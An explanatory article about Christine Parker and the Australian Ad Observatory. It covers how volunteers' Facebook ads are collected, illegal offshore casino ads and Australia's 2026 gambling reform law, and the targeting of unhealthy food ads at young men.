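# Christine Parker and the Australian Ad Observatory: research on targeted digital advertising

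## Why targeted ads are hard to see, and how the Observatory collects them

Christine Parker is a professor at Melbourne Law School and a chief investigator of the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national research centre funded by the Australian Research Council. Parker's research on online advertising draws on one of the centre's projects, the Australian Ad Observatory. Since its launch in October 2021, the Observatory has gathered the ads that Australian volunteers see on Facebook, because people outside the company otherwise have few ways to find out who sees which ads.

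The Observatory is a team project, and Parker's role in it has grown. ADM+S's page for the first phase, *The Australian Ad Observatory Project*, lists Mark Andrejevic of Monash University as lead investigator and Parker as one of several chief investigators. Its page for the second phase, *Australian Ad Observatory*, lists Parker as a co-leader with Andrejevic, Daniel Angus, Jean Burgess and Nicholas Carah. Parker is lead author of the project's gambling paper, *Addressing the Accountability Gap* (2023), by Parker, Albarrán-Torres and colleagues, and senior author of its food paper, *Unhealthy food advertising on social media* (2025), by Northcott, Sievert and colleagues. Parker also worked on environmental claims with Loup Cellard and Julian Bagnara, and is the fourth of thirteen names on *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report* (2024), by Angus, Obeid and colleagues, which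 explains how the project works.

Data collection is largely the work of Parker's colleagues. Angus and the data engineer Abdul Obeid, both at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), run it, and Lauren Hayden and Carah, both at the University of Queensland, lead the research on alcohol advertising.

### Dark ads, and three reasons someone might see one

Anyone can see a beer ad on a billboard or during the evening news, photograph it and complain about it. A Facebook ad reaches only the people whose feeds it appears in, and it has usually gone once they scroll past. Parker and colleagues call such advertising "dark" because the public can see neither the ads nor the workings of the system that places them. Machine-learning models that outsiders cannot inspect decide who receives each ad. Even a complete archive of the ads would mean little, they argue, without information about which users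 received which ads over time. Meta, Facebook's parent company, publishes a searchable ad library, but its record of non-political ads is partial and short-lived.

The project instead seeks observability, a term its researchers take from the scholars Rieder and Hofmann. It means the ability of regulators, researchers and the public to see, over time, which ads a platform shows to whom. Carah, Hayden and colleagues (2024) write in *Observing "tuned" advertising on digital platforms* that transparency is a necessary part of observability, but that platforms largely set its terms because they decide what information to release. Observability also needs tools that people outside the platforms control.

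"Targeting" is a hard term to apply precisely. Suppose a young man in Melbourne sees a burger ad on Facebook. The burger chain may have asked Facebook to show the ad to men aged 18 to 24. Or it may have asked for all adults in Melbourne, and Facebook's delivery algorithm sent the ad mostly to young men because they tap on burger ads more than other people do. Or he may have seen it just because he spends four hours a day on Facebook and sees many ads of all kinds. The Observatory's record would look much the same in each case, showing that a young man's browser displayed a burger ad at a particular time.

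Parker and co-authors use "targeting" for selection by either the advertiser or the algorithm. Carah and colleagues use it only for selection by fixed categories such as age or gender, and call the algorithm's continuous adjustment "tuning". They date the shift towards tuning to about 2013, when Facebook and Google began to rely more on statistical association. Advertisers could now upload a list of existing customers and have Facebook find similar people. Later tools let advertisers supply loose pictures, text and buttons, which the system assembles into different ads for different people, keeping whatever works. An advertiser may not have asked for its ads to go mainly to young men, or even know that they do. Mere exposure, as with the man with four hours to spare, is not targeting under either definition, and any claim about targeting has to rule it out first.

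### From a volunteer's feed to a database

The Observatory collects ads through data donation, in which volunteers let software copy the ads in their feeds and send the copies to researchers. ADM+S told prospective volunteers that they had to live in Australia, use Facebook and be at least 18. Volunteers first complete a short survey on details such as their age and gender, and can leave out any they prefer to keep private. They are anonymous to the researchers.

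Volunteers then install a plugin, a small add-on for a desktop web browser. While they scroll through Facebook as usual, the plugin looks for posts labelled "Sponsored", copies them with the time and sends them to the project. It does not collect posts by friends or anything else in the feed. The idea came partly from two American projects, one by the news organisation ProPublica and one at New York University.

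The Observatory also collects Facebook's own explanation for each ad. A user who clicks the three dots in the corner of an ad can open a short note headed "Why Am I Seeing This Ad", or WAIST, and the project stores the reasons in these notes as tags. The most common reasons are age, gender and location, followed by interests. By September 2023 the project had gathered 324,868 different interest labels, ranging from broad ones like "Music" to specific ones like "Taylor Swift". Tags for education, job or relationship status are rare. The tags are Facebook's account of its own conduct, so they are only a clue to how an ad reached its viewer.

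A lot of advertising text appears inside images, where an ordinary text search cannot find it. The project uses optical character recognition to make the words in these images searchable, and an object-detection program called YOLO ("You Only Look Once") to find logos. Approved researchers can use a dashboard to filter the collected ads by wording, date, WAIST tag or the viewer's broad demographic group, and download the results. Volunteers have their own dashboard, which shows the ads they have donated.

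Each research team then has to decide which ads belong to its topic. The team on green claims searched for words such as "sustainable" and checked the results by hand. The alcohol researchers matched a list of known brands and retailers to their Facebook pages, which works because a few large companies dominate the trade. The gambling researchers needed both methods because illegal operators don't appear on any official register. None of these searches catches everything, and the count of alcohol ads includes only those from companies on the list.

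Northcott and colleagues reported in 2025 that the code and the ads, with some of the demographic information removed, were going into a public archive through a separate body, the Australian Internet Observatory. That body now supplies data donation and screen capture tools to social researchers more widely, according to its *2026 Mid-Point Co-Design Overview* (2026).

### The 2022 election ad

The project's first major use came before the Australian federal election of May 2022. Angus and colleagues report that its logo detection found an ad with the emblems of three rival parties: Labor, the Liberal National Party and the Greens. The ad referred to a group and a website that lacked the disclosure of party affiliation that the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) requires. Journalists at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), a partner in the project, linked the website to a candidate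 for One Nation, a right-wing populist party, who was campaigning on "freedom" and was known for anti-vaccine views. After the ABC's coverage, One Nation withdrew its endorsement and the AEC investigated.

Axel Bruns, a QUT colleague, took notes on a talk Angus gave about the case that November. In *Social Media Advertising in the 2022 Australian Federal Election*, Bruns (2022) reports that the website promoted several far-right candidates and that the AEC judged the advertising clearly illegal. The AEC may have recorded the same case in milder terms in its *Compliance & Enforcement Activities*. One entry there concerns a social media communication of 11 April 2022 by an entity called Join The Conversation. It lists the alleged breach as "unauthorised electoral matter" and the outcome as an amended authorisation. The date and type of breach fit the Observatory's ad, but the entry does not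 mention the project, so the match is an inference.

The case illustrates what the system does well. Software found something strange in a collection of ads too large for anyone to read through, and people then worked out what it was by making phone calls and checking company registers. A search for One Nation's name would presumably have missed it.

It also appeared to be an isolated find. On the eve of the vote, Angus and Bruns (2022), in *The Australian Ad Observatory*, reported no significant or widespread dark-ad campaign and said they could trace all the political ads they had seen to an authorised source. That is hard to reconcile with the One Nation case, unless the authorisation had been corrected by then. They relied on about 1,700 volunteers and could not see ads that ran only on phones, so they would have missed a mobile-only campaign.

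### How large the collection is

Published totals differ, mainly because people counted different things at different dates. The project counts each distinct advertisement as a unique ad, and each time it appears in a volunteer's feed as an observation. If a bank's ad reaches three volunteers, one of them twice, that makes one unique ad and four observations.

Angus and colleagues report 728,925 observations of 279,450 distinct ads in the year to 6 December 2022, the best-documented period. By the end of that year 1,945 people had signed up. ADM+S's media release *Findings from the largest collection of online targeted advertisements revealed* (2024) gives the largest count of unique ads, 357,849, donated by more than 2,000 volunteers between July 2021 and December 2023. July 2021 is before the public launch, so this count may include some testing. For the whole first phase, ADM+S gives 328,107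 unique ads from 1,909 participants, but no closing date. When Parker and colleagues wrote in 2023 of "more than 750,000 ads", they must have meant observations, because by the end of that year the project had collected fewer than half that many unique ads.

The distinction matters for more than bookkeeping. Angus and colleagues fitted a straight line to the relation between how often volunteers saw an advertiser's ads and how many volunteers saw them:

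number of observers = 0.16 × number of observations + 2.15

From this they suggest that the same user sees an ad about six times on average. But each point on their graph combines all the ads from one advertiser's Facebook page, so the figure is better read as six ads from the same advertiser. The average distinct ad appeared only 2.6 times across all volunteers. Some advertisers are far from the line. Ads from the hosiery brand Snag Tights appeared 1,069 times to just 98 people, or nearly eleven each, while ads from the conservation charity WWF Australia appeared 2,514 times to 423 people, or about six each. Snag Tights' concentration is what one would expect if a person or an algorithm had picked the audience, but we can't tell which from these counts.

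### Who is missing, and when

The volunteers are not a random sample of Australians, or of Australian Facebook users. Recruitment was slow until April and May 2022, when sign-ups rose steeply within weeks after the ABC's election coverage linked to the plugin and the project appeared on national television, including a commercial breakfast show. Angus and colleagues assume that many recruits came from the ABC's online audience, which tends to be middle-aged or older, left-leaning and university-educated, as do the volunteers. Rural areas are underrepresented. Measured by the number of ad observations, the spread of age and gender is fairly close to a commercial estimate of Facebook's Australian users (Facebook's own figures were unavailable), but there are too few women under 45 and too many men over 55.

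For ethical reasons, the project also recruited only adults, so it has no record of the ads minors see. The plugin works only for Facebook on a desktop or laptop computer, so it collects nothing from Instagram, TikTok or phones, at least until the mobile tools of the second phase fill the gap. Younger people are the most likely to be on their phones, so both exclusions limit what the project can record about them.

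Facebook alters the code of its pages to stop ad blockers from recognising ads, a practice that Angus and colleagues call obfuscation. This also tends to defeat the plugin, which has to recognise ads in order to copy them. Collection dropped sharply around July 2022 and had gaps in September and October while the developers rewrote the plugin to catch up. An advertiser whose campaign ran only in those weeks, for instance around the football finals, could be missing from the data.

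Obfuscation also makes the ads that the Observatory does collect harder to analyse. Facebook jumbles the text of buttons such as "Shop Now" or draws the words as graphics. The project could identify a button in only 179,098 of the year's 728,925 observations, so any count of such buttons is a minimum.

About a third of the people who signed up never donated any ads, apparently because Facebook served them a version of its page in which the plugin couldn't detect ads. Nobody on the project knows why they got that version. If Facebook assigned versions at random, the main effect is a smaller sample, but if the version depended on something about the user, the remaining two-thirds are skewed in a way that no one outside Facebook can measure.

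Those who could donate ads gave very different numbers of them. Most gave fewer than 1,000, and the average was about 560, but one person gave 25,788, or about 3.5 per cent of the year's observations. If that person were interested in betting and saw many gambling ads as a result, gambling ads would look more common across the whole collection. Angus and colleagues therefore warn against reading the prevalence of any theme directly from the totals.

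How much these limits matter depends on the claim. One captured copy is enough to prove that an ad ran on Facebook in Australia, however unrepresentative the sample is. The project's handful of illegal casino ads is evidence of this kind. The data can also show which volunteers received an ad, but not whether they looked at it, because the plugin doesn't record attention or clicks. Not finding an ad is much weaker evidence that it didn't run, for the reasons Angus and Bruns gave about the election.

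Researchers can't use the share of alcohol or fast-food ads in this collection to estimate the share that Australians see nationally. Statistical weighting could correct for age and gender, where outside benchmarks exist, but it could do little about other differences between Australians in general and people who read about a research plugin on the ABC's website and decide to install it.

Comparisons between groups of volunteers fall somewhere in between. Northcott and colleagues, comparing young men with everyone else, divided each person's unhealthy food ads by all the ads that person had donated. A man who spends four hours a day on Facebook therefore doesn't skew the comparison just by seeing more ads. The division can't show whether the fairly small number of young men who joined resemble the many who did not, which is why Northcott and colleagues call their results indicative.

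## Illegal casino ads and the gap in platform responsibility

To look for illegal gambling ads in a collection this size, researchers first have to decide what counts as a gambling ad. Parker and colleagues define gambling as the commercialisation of controlled experiences of risk, which covers poker, roulette, slot machines, lotteries and sports betting. But software can only search for words, and words about luck and prizes also appear in ads for charity raffles and horoscopes. The team therefore used keywords only for operators that no official register lists.

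The team searched for the illegal ads using keywords such as "casino", "slots" and "pokie", the Australian word for a slot machine. They went through the results by hand and traced each advertiser to the company behind it and the country where it was based. They then checked the names against a public list of blocked gambling websites kept by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which enforces the law on online gambling.

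### Four ads for BitStarz

The search found four ads for BitStarz, an online casino that takes Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies as well as Australian dollars. The Interactive Gambling Act 2001 prohibits anyone from offering online casino games such as roulette, blackjack or slots for money to people in Australia, and from publishing ads for them there. Licensed companies may take online bets on sport and racing.

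Facebook showed the four ads to at least four volunteers in July and August 2022. The WAIST tags listed the viewers' location in Australia as a reason for showing the ads, and the pictures included Australian flags. ACMA has said that offshore casinos commonly use the flag to suggest official approval they don't have.

In 2021, the year before the ads ran, ACMA found that the casino BitStarz was illegally serving customers in Australia and warned it to stop. ACMA also put BitStarz's web address on the blocked list, along with seven "mirror" addresses that differed only slightly.

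The four copies prove that Facebook delivered ads for an illegal casino to people it had identified as being in Australia, after the regulator had publicly acted against that casino. They don't show how common such advertising was. The volunteers may have received more than four, because the search would miss ads without the right keywords and the plugin began to miss many ads around July 2022, when BitStarz was advertising. Parker and colleagues think that many other Australians probably saw these ads. That seems likely, given how few people had the plugin, but it is an inference.

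The flags and tags also show unusually clearly that the ads were targeted. The advertiser evidently wanted to reach Australians, and Facebook gave location as a reason for showing them the ads. Four examples are not enough to show whether Facebook's algorithm also steered the ads towards people prone to gambling problems, as Parker and colleagues suggest it could. That is a question for the later pilot with people at risk of gambling harm.

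### How a barred casino could still advertise

Parker and colleagues blame weak enforcement across borders, gaps in the Act, and Meta's failure to apply its own rules.

BitStarz's parent company, Dama N.V., operates from the Caribbean island of Curaçao and runs many other casinos that are illegal in Australia. By 2023 ACMA had issued 48 formal warnings against it. Australian law allows fines of up to A$10.3 million a day, but the threat is weak when regulators in the host country refuse to cooperate. In practice, ACMA's most effective tool is asking Australian internet providers to block sites. Its blocklist had about 700 addresses in 2023. ACMA says roughly half of the services it blocks then leave the Australian market. Most of the others open mirror sites, which ACMA then has to find and block.

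ACMA could ask an internet provider to block BitStarz's site, but it had no power to ask Facebook to block an ad for it. Parker and colleagues call this a "blind spot" in the law. This gap presumably weakened the website blocks too, because a casino could conveniently use a Facebook ad to tell customers about a new mirror address.

They also find a gap in the ban on advertising itself. The Act prohibited publishing an ad for an illegal casino "in Australia", but an ad on a website counted as published there only if most of the site's visitors were likely to be physically in the country. Facebook has billions of users and Australia has fewer than 30 million people, so Facebook as a whole could never meet that test. Facebook therefore probably did not break the law when it showed people the BitStarz ad because they were Australians, although a small Australian news site would have broken it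 by running the same ad.

This reading was uncertain. Lawyers could argue over whether Facebook is one global website or several regional ones, and ACMA said only that the definition "potentially" excluded sites with a global audience. Parker and colleagues also say the gap was no accident, because American platforms had long argued that they merely carry other people's content. Their evidence is the general history of platform regulation, not the drafting of the Australian definition. The Act was passed in 2001, three years before Facebook was founded, and its drafters might have been thinking only of national websites.

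A later case suggests that the definition protected platforms more than the people who post on them. ACMA's *Investigation Report* (2026) concerns the mixed martial arts fighter Jamie Mullarkey, who promoted an illegal gambling service called Leon on Instagram between April and August 2025. Instagram's audience is as global as Facebook's, yet ACMA found that Mullarkey's posts were ads published in Australia. It gave him a formal warning, announced in *Mixed martial arts fighter warned for promoting illegal online gambling site* (2026). ACMA could do this because he was a known individual, whereas the advertiser in the BitStarz case was in Curaçao and had ignored ACMA before.

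The remaining explanation is Meta's own policy. It required gambling advertisers to give evidence that they held a licence, or were otherwise operating lawfully, in the territories they wanted to target. When the ABC asked about the BitStarz ads, Meta replied that gambling advertisers must follow local law and get its authorisation before they start. It also confirmed that this advertiser was "authorised". (The ABC journalist, Casey Briggs, is a co-author of the paper.)

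Meta's reply that the advertiser was authorised makes its position look worse. It means Meta either accepted evidence that could not have been valid for Australia or never properly checked, whereas an unauthorised advertiser might have evaded its system. Parker and colleagues point out that Meta could have compared the name "BitStarz", which was prominent in the ads' text and pictures, with ACMA's public list. The policy failed in this case, but it is unclear at which step, because the researchers don't know what the advertiser submitted or whether a person read it, and the policy didn't require Meta to approve each ad.

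### Making the platform answer for the ad

Parker and colleagues' main proposal is to make a platform liable for publishing an illegal ad targeted at people in the country that prohibits it, if the platform could have known and controlled who the audience was. This is broader than liability for *knowingly* running illegal ads, because a platform could not avoid it by choosing not to check.

The WAIST tags support the condition about the audience, because Facebook could hardly give location as a reason without some idea of where the user was. They don't show that Facebook knew the ads were illegal, though it could easily have found out for BitStarz. The Observatory's small team could read text inside images with standard software, so Meta must have been able to do the same. A casino that changed its name every month would be harder to catch, and a fair version of the rule would need to specify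 how much checking is enough.

They also want Australia to follow the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 law on online platforms, and require platforms to remove illegal ads quickly once they know about them. The DSA makes prompt removal a condition of a platform's protection from liability for what its users post, rather than a direct requirement. The practical effect is similar because a platform that ignores a valid notice runs a legal risk.

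Removal on notice depends on somebody seeing the ad and reporting it. Only the people the system picks see a dark ad, and those who respond to casino ads are not the most likely to complain about them. Reports can also come too late. The volunteers saw the BitStarz ads in July and August 2022, and the ABC reported on them in March 2023. A notice sent that March would have achieved little unless the campaign was still running. Removal on notice therefore works much better if outsiders can search the ads, which is one reason Parker and colleagues also call for compulsory ad libraries.

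Their last legal argument is that Meta may have engaged in misleading conduct, because its published policy on gambling ads implied that it had proper checks in place when it did not. They are right to put this cautiously ("arguably", "potentially"), since a rule that advertisers must supply evidence is not quite a promise that no illegal ad will ever appear. If BitStarz or its agent gave Meta false documents, Meta could say that it was deceived too. The argument would be much stronger with proof that Meta routinely ignored its own rule, which the authorisation of one advertiser does not provide.

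Parker and colleagues drew support from a case that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the main consumer regulator, brought against Meta in 2022 over ads that used pictures of celebrities to promote cryptocurrency scams. The Observatory also found many ads of this type. The ACCC argued that Meta was partly responsible for the deception because repeated complaints and press coverage should have alerted it. The argument for holding Meta responsible is weaker in the BitStarz case, because there is no record of complaints to Meta before the ads ran. The court had not decided the ACCC case when Parker and colleagues cited it in 2023, so it showed only that a regulator thought the argument worth making.

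The ACCC also recommended in 2023 that social media platforms have a binding duty to prevent and remove scams. Australia has since added a Scams Prevention Framework to its competition and consumer law. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) says the framework focuses on whether companies have suitable compliance systems, so a regulator does not have to show that a platform misled anyone about its policy.

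### What Parliament passed in August 2026

On 19 August 2026 the Australian Parliament passed the Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Act 2026. According to the Department of Infrastructure (2026), it received Royal Assent on 26 August and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Act comes close to the main proposal in the 2023 paper. It prohibits social media services from publishing ads for illegal gambling services in Australia, and from authorising or causing their publication. Johnson Winter Slattery puts the maximum penalty for a company at 25,000 penalty units, or A$9.1 million. The old maximum for publishing such an ad was 180 units. That would be 900 units with the usual fivefold increase for companies, or about A$328,000 at the current rate. The firm mentions no requirement to notify the platform first, so the ban appears to go further than a duty to remove ads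 once notified.

It is harder to establish whether the majority-of-visitors test survives. The Department of Infrastructure's *Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026 Bill overview* (2026), which accompanied a draft released for comment in May, describes a replacement under which an ad on an online service would count as published in Australia if a user in Australia saw it or could have seen it. The department said it aimed to reach large platforms, such as social media sites, that the old rule did not cover.

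That was the draft, and Johnson Winter Slattery's summary of the Act as passed does not cover the definition. Parliament very probably kept the new definition or something close to it, because a ban on social media services publishing these ads "in Australia" would be nearly useless under the old test, since no global platform has an Australian majority. This is an inference from the purpose of the ban. The Federal Register of Legislation lists a consolidated version of the *Interactive Gambling Act 2001* (2001) prepared for 1 January 2027, which will show the definition Parliament adopted.

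The other blind spot is clearly gone. ACMA can now order a platform to take down an illegal gambling ad within 24 hours, or longer if ACMA allows. It can give the same order to the user who posted the ad or the company hosting it. It can also order search engines to delete links to illegal gambling services and app stores to remove their apps. The penalty for ignoring an order is 1,000 penalty units. These orders come from the regulator, whereas the DSA also lets ordinary users notify a platform. ACMA still has to learn that an ad exists before it can order its removal.

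The Act also addresses the difficulty of policing offshore casinos by placing duties on companies that Australia can regulate. As far as is reasonably practicable, banks and payment systems must prevent transfers to illegal gambling services, and internet providers, search engines and app stores must prevent access to them. These duties could hurt an offshore casino more than losing its Facebook ads, although a customer who already holds Bitcoin can pay BitStarz without using a bank.

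Nothing in Johnson Winter Slattery's summary corresponds to the misleading-conduct argument. But ACMA gains the power to demand information and documents from online services to monitor compliance with parts of the Act. If that power extends to the ban on illegal ads, ACMA could ask Meta what evidence an advertiser supplied and who checked it, which Parker and colleagues had no means of finding out.

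The ban may be harder to apply to promotions that don't look like ads. AdNews' *Australian influencers found advertising illegal offshore gambling sites* (2026) describes influencers who film ordinary entertainment clips and cut briefly to footage of themselves using a casino app. One of the casinos is Rainbet, another cryptocurrency casino registered in Curaçao. The Mullarkey case suggests that an influencer paid for such a clip is publishing an ad, but a platform's automated checks may not recognise it as one. The Observatory's plugin wouldn't have collected the clip either, because it copies only posts that Facebook labels "Sponsored".

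Several people can claim some credit for the new rules. In *Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026, second reading*, Senator Sarah Henderson (2026) credited the Coalition, the conservative opposition, which had negotiated amendments with the Labor government, with making publishers directly liable for illegal gambling ads. But *Beyond Harm Minimisation*, by the gambling law firm Senet, records that the government had proposed in May to extend the prohibition to social media and hosting services. The May overview doesn't list the separate ban for social media services, which carries the higher penalty, so that ban may well have been added later.

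The overlap with the 2023 paper doesn't show that the paper caused any of this. Neither Henderson's speech nor the announcement by the Australian Government (2026) mentions the Observatory. ACMA had already discussed the weakness in the definition in its 2022 submission to a parliamentary inquiry.

### Why Parliament stopped short of a full ban

That inquiry, chaired by the Labor MP Peta Murphy, reported in June 2023 and recommended a complete ban on ads for online gambling (The Daily Aus, *Government's changes to gambling ads pass Parliament*). Parker and colleagues write that the ban was to be phased in over three years, starting with ads on online platforms because of the harm done by using people's data to track, profile and target them. The government took more than 1,000 days to respond, according to the gambling-law association IMGL (2026).

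The Act instead allows licensed betting companies to keep advertising online under conditions. A platform must take reasonable steps to show betting ads only to logged-in adults who have not opted out. The Act also creates a national register where people can opt out of such ads on every service at once, though this will start later. Betting ads may not run during live sport, except horse, harness and greyhound racing.

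Prime Minister Anthony Albanese justified the compromise as "letting adults have a punt if they want to" while keeping betting ads away from children, according to the betting-industry site SBC News (2026). The communications minister, Anika Wells, called the package "balanced, practical and enforceable". Henderson also appealed to personal choice and defended the industry by saying that thoroughbred racing is worth more than A$13 billion to the economy and directly employs 100,000 people.

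These reasons help to explain why a government might avoid a fight over a full ban on betting ads, but not all of them bear on advertising. Adults could still bet under such a ban, much as they can still buy cigarettes. Henderson's figures describe the size of thoroughbred racing, not how much of it depends on betting ads, and racing already has exemptions from the new rules.

The claim that the package is enforceable deserves more scrutiny, because a partial ban is in one respect harder to police than a full one. Under a full ban, a single captured copy of a betting ad in an Australian's Facebook feed would be evidence of a breach, as it was for BitStarz. Under the Act, the same ad may be legal, and an investigator has to know whether the person who saw it was over 18, logged in and still opted in, and what the platform had done to check. The Act helps by putting the onus on the platform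 to show that it took reasonable steps. But the Observatory recruits only adults, so it could not detect betting ads that reach children, the group the government says it most wants to protect.

Parker and colleagues warned in 2023 that blanket bans would remain vulnerable as long as outsiders had little ability to monitor targeted ads. Casino ads were already under such a ban when BitStarz bought its four ads.

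## Unhealthy food, alcohol and green claims: who is shown what

Online casino ads are illegal in Australia, so one captured copy was enough to make the case against BitStarz. Research on ads for legal products, like burgers, has to rely on patterns, such as which ads a company runs and who receives them. These patterns are harder to establish with a few hundred volunteers.

In early 2024 the Australian government was consulting on a ban on marketing unhealthy food online, intended to protect children. Parker and Tanita Northcott, a research fellow at Melbourne Law School, designed a study to find out whether such a ban would also help young adults, and whether it should cover ads that show a brand but no food.

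Software can't easily tell whether the food in an ad is healthy, so the team searched the ads for company names instead. They started from a government guide to the kinds of food and drink that companies should not promote to children, including fast food, confectionery and sugary drinks. They then listed every brand with at least 1 per cent of the Australian market in any of these categories and added delivery companies such as Uber Eats, which mostly promote fast food. This gave them 79 search terms. In the year to 6 December 2022, the terms matched 1,703 unique ads from 141 advertisers, and 367 volunteers saw these ads 5,995 times in total. Fast-food chains accounted for half of these observations, and KFC and McDonald's alone for a quarter.

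In this study, an "unhealthy food ad" is an ad that promotes one of the listed brands. The list leaves out small companies, so ads for a local kebab shop aren't counted. Some ads for coffee or vegetables are counted because the company selling them is better known for burgers.

### Were young men targeted?

Men aged 18 to 24 accounted for 16 per cent of the unhealthy food ad observations but only 5 per cent of all ad observations. If Facebook had spread the food ads evenly, the two figures would have been about the same. Fast food made up 71 per cent of the food ads these men saw, compared with 50 per cent for all volunteers.

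Sixteen per cent of 5,995 is about 959 observations. One volunteer, whom the researchers call "Jimmy", donated 201 of them, or about a fifth, so the finding might reflect his feed more than those of young men in general. As a crude check, leaving out his food ads lowers young men's share from 16 to about 13 per cent. That is still far above 5, so the pattern is weaker without Jimmy but remains.

Northcott and colleagues dealt with the problem more generally by using medians. They ranked the volunteers in each group by the share of their ads that were for unhealthy food and took the middle person's figure, so Jimmy counts as one young man however many ads he donated. The median was 2.8 per cent for men aged 18 to 24, the highest for any combination of age and gender. For everyone aged 18 to 24 it was 2.2 per cent, the highest for any age group.

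A share of 2.8 per cent is about one ad in 36, much lower than in the browsing sessions the paper illustrates. In one, Jimmy saw seven unhealthy food ads in about five minutes, nearly a quarter of the ads he scrolled past. In another, a young man called "Noah" saw five ads, including three in a row for unhealthy food within 42 seconds. The researchers chose these sessions because they were the most extreme in the dataset. Jimmy's session was unusual even for him, as he saw 201 food ads over 138 sessions, an average of about one and a half per session.

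Most volunteers, 71 per cent, saw no unhealthy food ads. Young people made up 9 per cent of the volunteers but 20 per cent of those who saw at least one. If both percentages come from the same pool of volunteers, nearly two-thirds of the young volunteers saw such an ad, compared with 29 per cent of volunteers overall. This comparison counts each person once, so volunteers who donated many ads can't distort it much. Time on Facebook doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because the young volunteers saw only 7 per cent of all ads, fewer per head than average.

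Something therefore made these ads more likely to reach the young men in the sample, which meets Parker's broad definition of targeting, but the plugin's data can't show what it was. Northcott and colleagues write that either the advertisers or the algorithms were responsible. Other companies may also have paid more to reach everyone else, leaving the ad space in young men's feeds to the burger chains. In an opinion piece in the *New Zealand Herald*, Northcott and Parker are less careful, and say the figures suggest that fast food "is marketed to them more aggressively". That sounds as if the advertisers chose to reach young men, which nobody has shown.

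A rule against advertisers choosing young men as an audience would achieve nothing if the algorithm shows them the ads without that targeting, but a ban on the ads themselves would work in either case.

### When an ad shows a brand and no burger

Product marketing shows or promotes a particular product, while brand marketing promotes only the company's name, logo or image. Most of the ads in the study showed unhealthy products. But when the team read 550 ads from KFC, McDonald's, Cadbury and the convenience chain 7-Eleven, they found many that would be hard to classify as either. In one, McDonald's golden arches traced the path of a bouncing football, and no food appeared. Cadbury pictured a player from the national women's rugby team against its trademark purple. Other ads showed only healthy items, such as vegetables for a kids' meal, or showed the unhealthy food so small or so artfully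 that a regulator might struggle to treat it as a product.

Some of the advertisers weren't food companies. The broadcaster FOX Sports offered a A$250 McDonald's voucher for the best comment on a round of Australian football. The Essendon football club ran a draw for people who bought Coca-Cola at a game. Coles, one of the two dominant supermarkets, promoted unhealthy products from a range of brands.

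The government's consultation offered three ways to draw the line. Applied to ads like these, they would probably work out as follows.

| Ad | Ban on products only | Brand ads allowed if they show a healthy product | Ban on products and brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFC's free delivery with a Zinger Stacker burger | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Vegetables for a fast-food kids' meal | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
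| Golden arches and a football, no food | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| FOX Sports' McDonald's voucher | Allowed | Banned if the rule covers broadcasters | Banned if the rule covers broadcasters |

Parker, Northcott and colleagues argued for a broad ban on online junk-food ads in the *ADM+S submission to the Feasibility study* (2024), using an early version of the food analysis. They wanted the ban to cover even a passing mention of Cadbury in a football ad, as Northcott explains in Melbourne Law School's *Online junk-food ads should be banned*. The 2025 paper makes the full case for a ban that covers brands as well as products, applies to every kind of advertiser, and protects viewers of all ages.

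The argument about brands rests on earlier experiments and a prediction. The experiments suggest that a fast-food brand can influence what people want to eat even when the ad shows none of its unhealthy food. In one that Northcott and colleagues cite, ads for healthy fast-food meals made children like fast food more but didn't lead them to choose healthier meals. The prediction is that companies would respond to a ban on product ads by buying more brand ads. The Observatory's examples show that companies already make such ads, many of which connect the brand with sport or a good cause, but they can't show how much spending would shift to brand ads after a ban.

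The case for covering all ages is more mixed. Children see ads meant for adults, and some of the ads were plainly aimed at tired parents, such as one from McDonald's that promised "more peace and quiet" with a Happy Meal. Northcott and colleagues add that people aged 18 to 25 are still forming eating habits that may last for life. But the Observatory has no volunteers under 18, so the argument about children relies on other people's research. The claim that a ban would also protect the broader community is somewhat at odds with the finding that 71 per cent saw none of these ads, although they may well see them on their phones or on television. The Facebook evidence suggests that the direct benefit would go mostly to a minority in which young men are overrepresented.

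### What the industry says

The Australian Association of National Advertisers (AANA), which runs the industry's voluntary advertising codes, opposed the ban in its *Submission to Feasibility Study on options to limit unhealthy food marketing* (2024). It argued that the proposals would stop nearly all marketing of safe and legal food products to adults in order to limit what children see by accident. This is a serious objection, and data on how many burger ads a 22-year-old sees can't settle whether the government should stop him from seeing them.

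The AANA's evidence that bans fail is weaker. It cites Chile, where the share of children who were overweight or obese rose from 51.2 per cent in 2016, when strict rules were introduced, to 58 per cent in 2022, but the rate might have risen faster without them. Supporters of a ban can cite Chile too. In the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Feasibility study on options to limit unhealthy food marketing to children* (2026), researchers at the University of Wollongong and Deakin University report that Chileans' purchases of sugary drinks fell by about 24 per cent after the law. That law also put warning labels on packets and stopped schools from selling unhealthy food, so neither figure isolates the effect of restricting advertising.

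The AANA also says that food and drink ads attract only 2.36 per cent of the complaints to Ad Standards, the body that handles them. Targeted ads may draw few complaints just because the people who would object never see them, whereas few complaints about a billboard might mean that few people mind it. According to the feasibility study, Ad Standards upheld only 14 of 119 complaints about unhealthy food marketing to children between 2015 and 2020, under earlier versions of the codes. It often dismissed the others because the ads were not aimed mainly at children.

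The AANA's best argument is that a company that can never advertise under its own name has less reason to make its food healthier, because it couldn't promote the healthier products. The consultation's middle option would keep that incentive by allowing brand ads that show a healthy product, but ads of this kind made children in the experiment like fast food more.

Of the industry respondents to the consultation, 25 wanted brand ads exempt and two wanted them covered. Among the other respondents, mostly from health and community groups, 186 wanted them covered and 14 wanted them exempt.

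### What Britain did, and what Australia hasn't

The British ban was due in October 2025, according to Northcott and colleagues, but was delayed until January 2026. It prohibits paid online ads at any hour, and television ads between 5.30am and 9pm, for food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar. The online rule applies regardless of the viewer's age, as the Australian researchers recommend.

It did the opposite on brands. A company may still advertise its name and logo as long as no restricted product appears, so McDonald's could run its football ad in Britain. Companies with 249 or fewer employees are exempt, and so are posts on a company's own website or social media pages. If the researchers are right, brand ads should make up a growing share of food advertising in Britain from 2026.

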